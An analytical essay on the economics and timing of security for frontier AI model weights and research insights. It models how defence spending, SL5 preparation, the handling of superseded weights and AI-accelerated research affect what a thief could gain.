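The Gordon–Loeb model assumes that each extra dollar of protection prevents less loss than the one before. For the types of protection in the original paper, the best budget is at most about 37% of the loss the organisation would expect without protection.

Because it covers a single period, the model treats defences as if the organisation had to buy them all again every year. Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues (2021), in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction*, treat security as capital instead: a stock of equipment, software and trained staff that wears out gradually. They assume that a stock of K dollars reduces the yearly loss to VD / (1 + αK)^β. Each dollar of the stock costs its owner r + d a year, so the owner should keep building until one more dollar would prevent only that much loss a year. The best stock is then

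K* = (1/α) × [(αβVD / (r + d))^(1/(1+β)) − 1]

- V is the share of the exposed value that the organisation would expect to lose without defences.
- D is the value exposed each year, so VD is the expected yearly loss without defences.
- α (alpha) measures how much protection each dollar of capital buys.
- β (beta) measures how steeply losses fall as protection increases.
- r is the discount rate, or the return the money could have earned elsewhere.
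- d is the share of the defences that wears out each year. (Krutilla and colleagues write it as δ, which here stands for the decline of the asset.)

Suppose the yearly loss without defences is $100 million and β = 1. If α = 1 per million dollars, which is very optimistic, the first $1 million of capital halves the loss. If α = 0.01, halving the loss takes $100 million. The table compares defences that last only a year (r + d = 1) with defences that lose 20% of their value a year at a 10% discount rate (r + d = 0.3).

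| Capital needed to halve the loss | r + d | Best stock | Yearly cost of the stock | Yearly loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 | $9 million | $9 million | $10 million |
| $1 million | 0.3 | $17 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| $100 million | 1 | Nothing | Nothing | $100 million |
| $100 million | 0.3 | $83 million | $25 million | $55 million |

In both cases, the longer defences last, the larger the stock worth building. When protection is expensive, how long it lasts can determine whether the developer should build any.

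The formula assumes a constant yearly loss, which is roughly true of a series of equal models but not of a single one. Suppose r + d = 0.3 and the loss from a model starts at $100 million a year and halves every four months. If a new model replaces it every four months, the loss averages $72 million a year. If the first $1 million of defences halves the loss, the best stock is about $6 million for a single model with no successor and about $14 million for the series. If halving the loss takes $100 million of defences, the best stock is zero for the single model and about $55 million for the series.

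Krutilla and colleagues suggest that r + d usually lies between 0.13 and 0.53, partly because large organisations replace computer equipment every three to five years. They call this range illustrative because little is known about how quickly security software and staff skills lose value. In their version, the 37% limit applies to the yearly cost of the stock rather than to the stock itself. At r + d = 0.3, a developer could therefore justify a stock worth up to 1.2 times its yearly expected loss.

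### How long do strong defences take to build?

Developers can't put the strongest defences in place as soon as a valuable model appears, because some take longer than several model generations to build. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5, its highest security level, was not yet possible and that parts of it might take years. It generally advised developers to finish one level before paying for the next. But it advised those that need to move up several levels within a few years to start on the slowest measures early, while they work on the lower levels.

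Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out buildings, staff vetting and supply chains as slow to prepare. A facility for the highest insight level can take years because it needs specialised construction, strict accreditation and possibly government help. A developer also needs time to set up a vetting process and to find separate suppliers for different parts of its work. They advise any organisation that might need level 3 or higher within several years to consider preparing in all three areas, even if it doesn't yet know which level it will need.

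The most specific dates come from the SL5 Task Force, the industry group that Thiergart helps lead. In May 2025, Thiergart said the group wanted American laboratories to be able to adopt SL5 within three years, and that the work was probably already about three years late. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first draft of the group's requirements, was published in March 2026. It gives 2028 or 2029 as the target and says that meeting it "requires starting now". The target had not moved closer in those ten months and may have slipped.

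The draft concentrates on defences that a developer has to plan years ahead. Rooms that hold protected systems must have walls, floors and ceilings without gaps, shielding against stray radio signals that could reveal what the machines are doing, and, if safety codes allow, no windows. Builders should include the shielding in the original design where possible, because adding it later is presumably more expensive. This makes timing important, and IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* calls this an especially important time to act because companies are building AI data centres at an unprecedented rate.

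Chips may take even longer. The draft requires AI chips that protect a model's weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer. Chip makers have to add these features before tapeout, when they send the finished design to the factory, so developers have to ask for them during design. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor to isolate their memory, and makers of commercial chips don't promise protection against physical attacks. The group doesn't know whether suitable chips will be available in time.

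Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort lasting two to three years. Nevo, who also worked on both RAND reports, wants the US government to start with small prototype facilities that can run models but not train them from scratch. These could test the technology and serve as emergency shelters for models that turn out to be dangerous after training. Full-scale facilities would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

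Recent progress suggests these timetables are optimistic. In May 2025, Thiergart placed most frontier laboratories between SL2 and SL3. In December 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report in which two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3. Both estimates are informal, and the companies may have improved without reaching the next level. But if the estimates are roughly right, the two leading developers gained at most about one level in 19 months and are still two levels short of the goal.

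### Preparing without switching everything on

Nevo and the SL5 Task Force want developers to prepare the strongest defences without necessarily using them straight away. The Task Force hopes that a prepared developer could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Until then, day-to-day research could continue with fewer restrictions, so the developer would avoid much of the slowdown.

Suppose an unprepared developer would need three years to put a defence in place, and a prepared one would need six months. The 30 months saved cover seven or eight models. If the defence saves $40 million per model, as in the earlier example, preparation is worth about $300 million to a developer that is certain to need the defence, and about $150 million to one with an even chance.

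Even defences that take only six months to build come too late if the developer waits until a valuable model is finished. With a four-month half-life, the weights would lose 65% of their value before the defences were ready. The developer therefore has to decide whether to build them during training or earlier, based on a forecast of what the model will be able to do.

### When do lasting defences stop being worth it?

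A defence can become obsolete long before it breaks. Krutilla and colleagues note that how fast security software loses value is uncertain, because it depends on how attackers' methods develop. AI models that find software flaws have probably sped up that loss. If a defence loses most of its value within a year, r + d is close to 1 and there is little reason to build a large stock of defences. Krutilla and colleagues also suggest that renting equipment may be better than owning it when technology improves quickly.

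Some defences have to be renewed regularly. Under the SL5 draft, developers would repeat vetting for staff in the most sensitive posts every 13 months. At insight level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for replacing hardware after a short, fixed period. Some of the most secure equipment would therefore need replacing sooner than ordinary equipment.

A defence may also not suit the next generation of models or machines. A Lava Labs analysis reported in SecurityWeek concludes that companies can't use their existing data-centre designs as a blueprint for AI. Part of the problem is that chips are scarce, and builders who can't get the ones they want often choose others that isolate customers' work less well. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring tools designed for ordinary business networks may not cope with the volume of data in AI systems.

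The SL5 draft's security rules may not suit the way future models are trained. The draft would keep each set of machines with direct access to protected weights in a single building and strictly limit how much data could leave. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this might make it impossible to train a model across several distant data centres. If developers come to depend on training that way, they will have to change the rule or do their most important work elsewhere.

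The developer may also lose its lead, which would leave its models with little competitive value to protect. If there is a one-in-four chance of this each year and the defences have no resale value, the developer should add about 0.29 to r + d. In the example where the first $1 million halves the loss, that reduces the best stock of defences from $17 million to $12 million. The cut is smaller than one might expect because the defences would probably recover much of their cost before the developer lost its lead. Buildings can also change hands, and Nevo wants the government to own the full-scale facilities, which could then protect the models of whichever developer was ahead.

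The cost of SL5 is harder to justify. Suppose a developer releases three models a year worth $5 billion each, about the value of a version that initially earns $10 billion a year. At 0.2 thefts a year, its expected losses are $1.3 billion a year. Even if defences prevented every theft, they would be worth at most about $4 billion at r + d = 0.3, far less than the tens of billions in Nevo's proposal. Some of the proposed spending would presumably buy chips and power that the developer needs anyway, so the extra cost of security is smaller, but no public estimate separates the two.

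At that theft rate, commercial losses alone probably don't justify SL5, but harm to other people might. Krutilla and colleagues cite an extension of the Gordon–Loeb model that counts damage to outsiders. If that damage is more than 1.72 times the organisation's own losses, the upper limit on worthwhile spending exceeds the organisation's own expected losses. Governments would probably have to require the extra protection or share its cost.

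### What can follow each model's value down?

Developers can scale lasting defences to the models they expect over the next several years, and adjust other measures as each model's value changes. The two approaches often work together.

| Lasting defence | What the developer can adjust for each model |
|---|---|
| Shielded building with an isolated network | Which models run inside it |
| Hardware that limits outgoing data | How much data may leave |
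| Vetted security staff | Which models they watch most closely |
| System that requires two people to approve access | Which actions need approval, and who may approve them |
| Chips that keep weights encrypted outside the processor | Which models get the scarce secure chips |

For example, installing the hardware that limits outgoing data takes a long time, but its operators can set a new limit whenever a larger or more valuable model arrives. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify a limit because the right one depends on the size of the model and on the attackers the developer expects.

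Staffing is harder to adjust than it seems. Suppose a monitoring team costs $1 million a month and reduces the theft rate of the model it watches by 0.02 a year. If the weights are new and worth $1 billion, the team prevents about $1.5 million of expected loss in its first month. As the weights lose value, this monthly benefit falls below the team's cost after about two and a half months. A developer with only one model should then end the contract.

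But with a new model every four months, the developer would have to dismiss the team, then hire and vet a new one six weeks later. If it keeps the team and always assigns it to the newest model, the benefit averages $1.1 million a month, slightly more than the team costs. The developer should therefore treat the team as a lasting defence and change only which model it protects.

### What should happen to superseded weights?

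If every model starts out equally valuable and halves in value every four months, the newest accounts for half the total value of the developer's weights. Its predecessor accounts for a quarter, and all older models together account for the remaining quarter. A developer with room for two models in its most secure systems can therefore cover three quarters of the commercial value by keeping the newest two there. The true share is probably higher, because a thief who already has the newest model gains little from the older ones.

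Moving an old model to cheaper protection saves the most when customers still use the model. Answering millions of questions takes many chips, and moving the model to an ordinary data centre frees secure chips for its successor. An archived copy takes up only a few terabytes, so moving it out of a secure building saves almost nothing. It is better to leave that copy where it is, encrypted and disconnected from any network.

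The move must also leave no forgotten copies behind. RAND warns that a thief can steal weights from a well-defended developer if a less secure copy exists somewhere else. The snapshots engineers save during training are an obvious example, and FAI finds that existing security standards don't cover them well enough. A developer should therefore delete the snapshots it no longer needs before paying for more guards.

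Deleting every copy of an old model ends the risk of theft and the cost of protection. But the developer can no longer study the model or put it back into service, so deletion makes most sense for snapshots, failed experiments and test versions that nobody plans to use.

A model's age alone is a poor reason to relax its protection, because the model can remain dangerous after it loses its commercial value. The SL5 draft applies to "covered models", which each organisation designates by what they can do. A superseded model therefore stays protected until the organisation raises the threshold, for instance after an equally dangerous open-weight model appears.

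## What changes when models do AI research themselves?

A thief can use a stolen model that does research to help build its successor. The theft still benefits the thief after a better model appears, because the thief keeps whatever it has learned in the meantime. The model's weights may also contain some of its developer's insights. Stealing one of today's models would probably advance a thief's research by a few months at most, but models are quickly taking over research work.

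### Insights inside the weights

As Banerjee noted, a thief could learn a developer's methods by questioning a model trained on its internal research documents, because a model can often explain or repeat text from its training data. Google's internal coding assistant may be one such model.

Training on such documents weakens two of the defences described earlier. Limiting outgoing data doesn't help much, because an intruder with a staff password needs only a few pages of the model's answers to learn a method. Dividing staff into separate groups also achieves less if they all use a model trained on every group's secrets. RAND therefore lists controlling such training data among its measures for protecting insights. A developer can instead keep a confidential document out of the weights by letting the model read it only when an authorised employee asks about it.

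A model might also come up with an insight that nobody taught it. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's researchers said that people came up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, at least in the sample the company examined. But they said that the company's coding agent, Codex, helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. Someone who stole the model behind Codex might have been able to get similar ideas from it, given enough chips to test them.

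### Three months with a stolen model

Suppose a thief steals a model that makes research five times as fast, as in Banerjee's example, and uses it for three months before an equally good model is free to download. In those three months, the thief could do research that would otherwise take 15 months, a gain of 12 months. This is an upper bound because it assumes the model speeds up every part of research equally from the first day.

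Experiments are harder to speed up than coding or analysis, because they need computing power that the model can't create. If a share w of research time goes on waiting for experiments and the model makes everything else five times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by

1 / (w + (1 − w) / 5)

| Share of time spent waiting for experiments | Overall speed-up | Research done in three months, at the old pace |
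|---|---|---|
| None | 5 times | 15 months |
| 25% | 2.5 times | 7.5 months |
| 50% | 1.7 times | 5 months |
| 75% | 1.25 times | 3.8 months |

If waiting takes up half of research time, even an infinitely fast model could only double the pace. This estimate may be too pessimistic, since a good model could choose better experiments and waste less computing power on bad ones. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also describes computing power as a limit on progress that may matter more as other obstacles shrink.

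The thief also needs chips to run the model. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If 500 researchers each used that much, the bill would be $1.2 million a day, or about $78 million over three months of working days. A thief wouldn't pay OpenAI's profit margin, but chips that run the model can't run experiments at the same time. The amount needed is also growing fast. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson estimates that growth from the list-price value of the agents' work.

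### How much AI research do models do now?

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

In November, OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them without any human help.

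| Task | Completed without help | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 46%, up from 23% in March | October |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 35%, up from 13% in March | October |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% | August to mid-October |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 25% | August to mid-October |

EconoTimes notes that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better models may not explain all of the improvement.

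Anthropic measures how much of its AI research and development work Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. That share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude did none of the measured work entirely by itself. Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude judge how automated the work was, so the results depend partly on Claude's assessment of its own role.

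Neither company's task figures show how much faster research goes overall. METR tried to measure that during eleven weeks at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

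On those figures, AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. A thief who got the same benefit for three months would complete research that used to take about 5.2 months, a gain of 2.2 months. METR wouldn't be surprised if the total acceleration were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 times the old rate, so the gain could be anywhere from about three weeks to five months. These estimates cover only well-specified tasks, and readers can't check them properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers, so it evidently considers its know-how in this area worth guarding.

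A survey at OpenAI also suggests that the benefit of current agents is far smaller than a fivefold speed-up. The median respondent would give up 30% of the team's computing power to keep them, which implies that they consider having agents about as useful as having 43% more computing power.

A thief's gain also depends on what it could have used legally. If open-weight models already made its research 1.4 times as fast, a stolen model that made it 1.7 times as fast would add about one month's worth of unaided research over three months. The gap between stolen and open-weight models may be larger, because models' role in research has grown quickly. The share of work that Claude led rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, which is about how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. A rival using open-weight models in August may therefore have had research tools more like those Anthropic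 had in February.

### Could one theft erase a lead?

Aschenbrenner's greatest fear was that China would steal an automated AI researcher just before AI progress accelerated sharply. In *Situational Awareness*, he argued that China could then automate its own research and erase the American lead, even if it had been far behind. Both countries would have to hurry, with little time to make their systems safe. He ranked insights above weights in 2024 partly because no model could yet automate AI research.

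In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, China steals the leading American company's best model in early 2027. Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025) explains the scenario's security assumptions. American companies would protect their weights at security level 2 until 2026. They would then reach level 3, because models would start to speed up research and a lead would begin to compound. The theft would push the leading company to level 4, and a government effort would get it to level 5 in late 2027.

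By December 2026, some of these predictions looked good and others looked too fast.

| Forecast | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| American weights reach level 3 in 2026 | Two people familiar with the matter put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below it |
| China stays about six months behind until early 2027 | Leading open-weight models, mostly Chinese, were four to eight months behind in most comparisons |
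| China starts to unite its AI companies around mid-2026 | Moonshot and Z.ai were still publishing separate models in the second half of the year |
| American weights reach level 5 in late 2027 | An industry group was aiming for 2028 or 2029 |
| Models can make research 1,000 times as fast by December 2027 | Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before |

The match on security is only approximate. Dean's level 3 is stricter than RAND's wording because it requires a 95% chance of stopping an attacker from taking the weights within two months. Participants in discussions summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) in January thought that security at many laboratories was still closer to that of a university or start-up. The forecast lag also refers to models inside American companies, which public benchmarks don't cover.

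The 1,000-fold speed-up looks least likely to arrive on time. The rate of progress would have to double about every seven weeks to get there from a twofold speed-up in October 2026. Still, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Dean expected insights to remain easier to steal than weights. A thief might need only a kilobyte of the most useful information a month, and about 2,000 employees at the leading American company would have broad access to it through 2026. Automation would then let the company cut that number to about 200 and later 100. At the leak rate assumed earlier, the cut to 100 would reduce leaks from two a year to one every ten years. But the models that replace those employees would need the same access, so some of the risk would move from people to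 models.

Securing a model meant to speed up AI research can slow that research. In August 2026, OpenAI moved GPT-6 Astra to higher-security research systems because early evidence suggested that it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers had to shift work to other models, which took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

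### Does a stolen copy go out of date too soon to matter?

Some people argue that a leak matters less if the leader keeps improving its models faster than the thief can. If AI doubles the pace of progress, a stolen model falls behind the frontier twice as quickly, and its commercial half-life drops from twelve weeks to six.

That doesn't mean the thief gains less research from it. Suppose a leader's new model doubles its research speed, and each successor makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. A thief steals the first model on the day it is finished, and an open-weight equivalent of each model appears eight months after the original. The table shows how much research each party does in a year, measured in months of work at the old pace, assuming all have equal computing power.

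| | New model every four months | New model every two months |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 38 | 83 |
| Thief who builds successors as fast as the leader | 38 | 83 |
| Thief who uses the stolen model until a better free one appears | 24 | 26 |
| Rival who steals nothing and waits for free models | 16 | 18 |

A thief who can't build successors to the stolen model gains eight months of research over the honest rival at either pace of progress. But with faster progress, this thief ends the year 57 months of research behind the leader instead of 14, so the stolen copy doesn't threaten the lead, although it is still useful. A thief who can build successors as fast as the leader keeps up completely, and gains far more from the theft when progress is fast.

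A thief's ability to build successors therefore matters more than how quickly the stolen copy goes out of date. For now, the thief would need skilled researchers, since METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. The thief would also need enough chips to train and test new models. Moonshot's struggle to serve its customers in July suggests that at least one leading Chinese company is short of chips. Aschenbrenner expected China to overcome this shortage, possibly by building more data centres and power plants than the United States, and AI Frontiers makes a similar argument about China's energy supply.

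The longer open-weight models take to match a stolen model, the more a thief with fewer resources gains from it. If the leader finishes a new model every four months and free equivalents appear after four months instead of eight, a thief who can't build successors would gain only four months of research. If developers stopped publishing models that can do research, the thief could keep gaining for as long as the stolen model was better than anything the thief could get legally.

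Aschenbrenner also argued that the United States needs more than a slight lead, because one or two years would leave time to make powerful AI safe but one or two months would not. On public benchmarks, the lead in 2026 is already well below a year, so a theft that gained a rival even two months of research could erase a quarter to a half of it.
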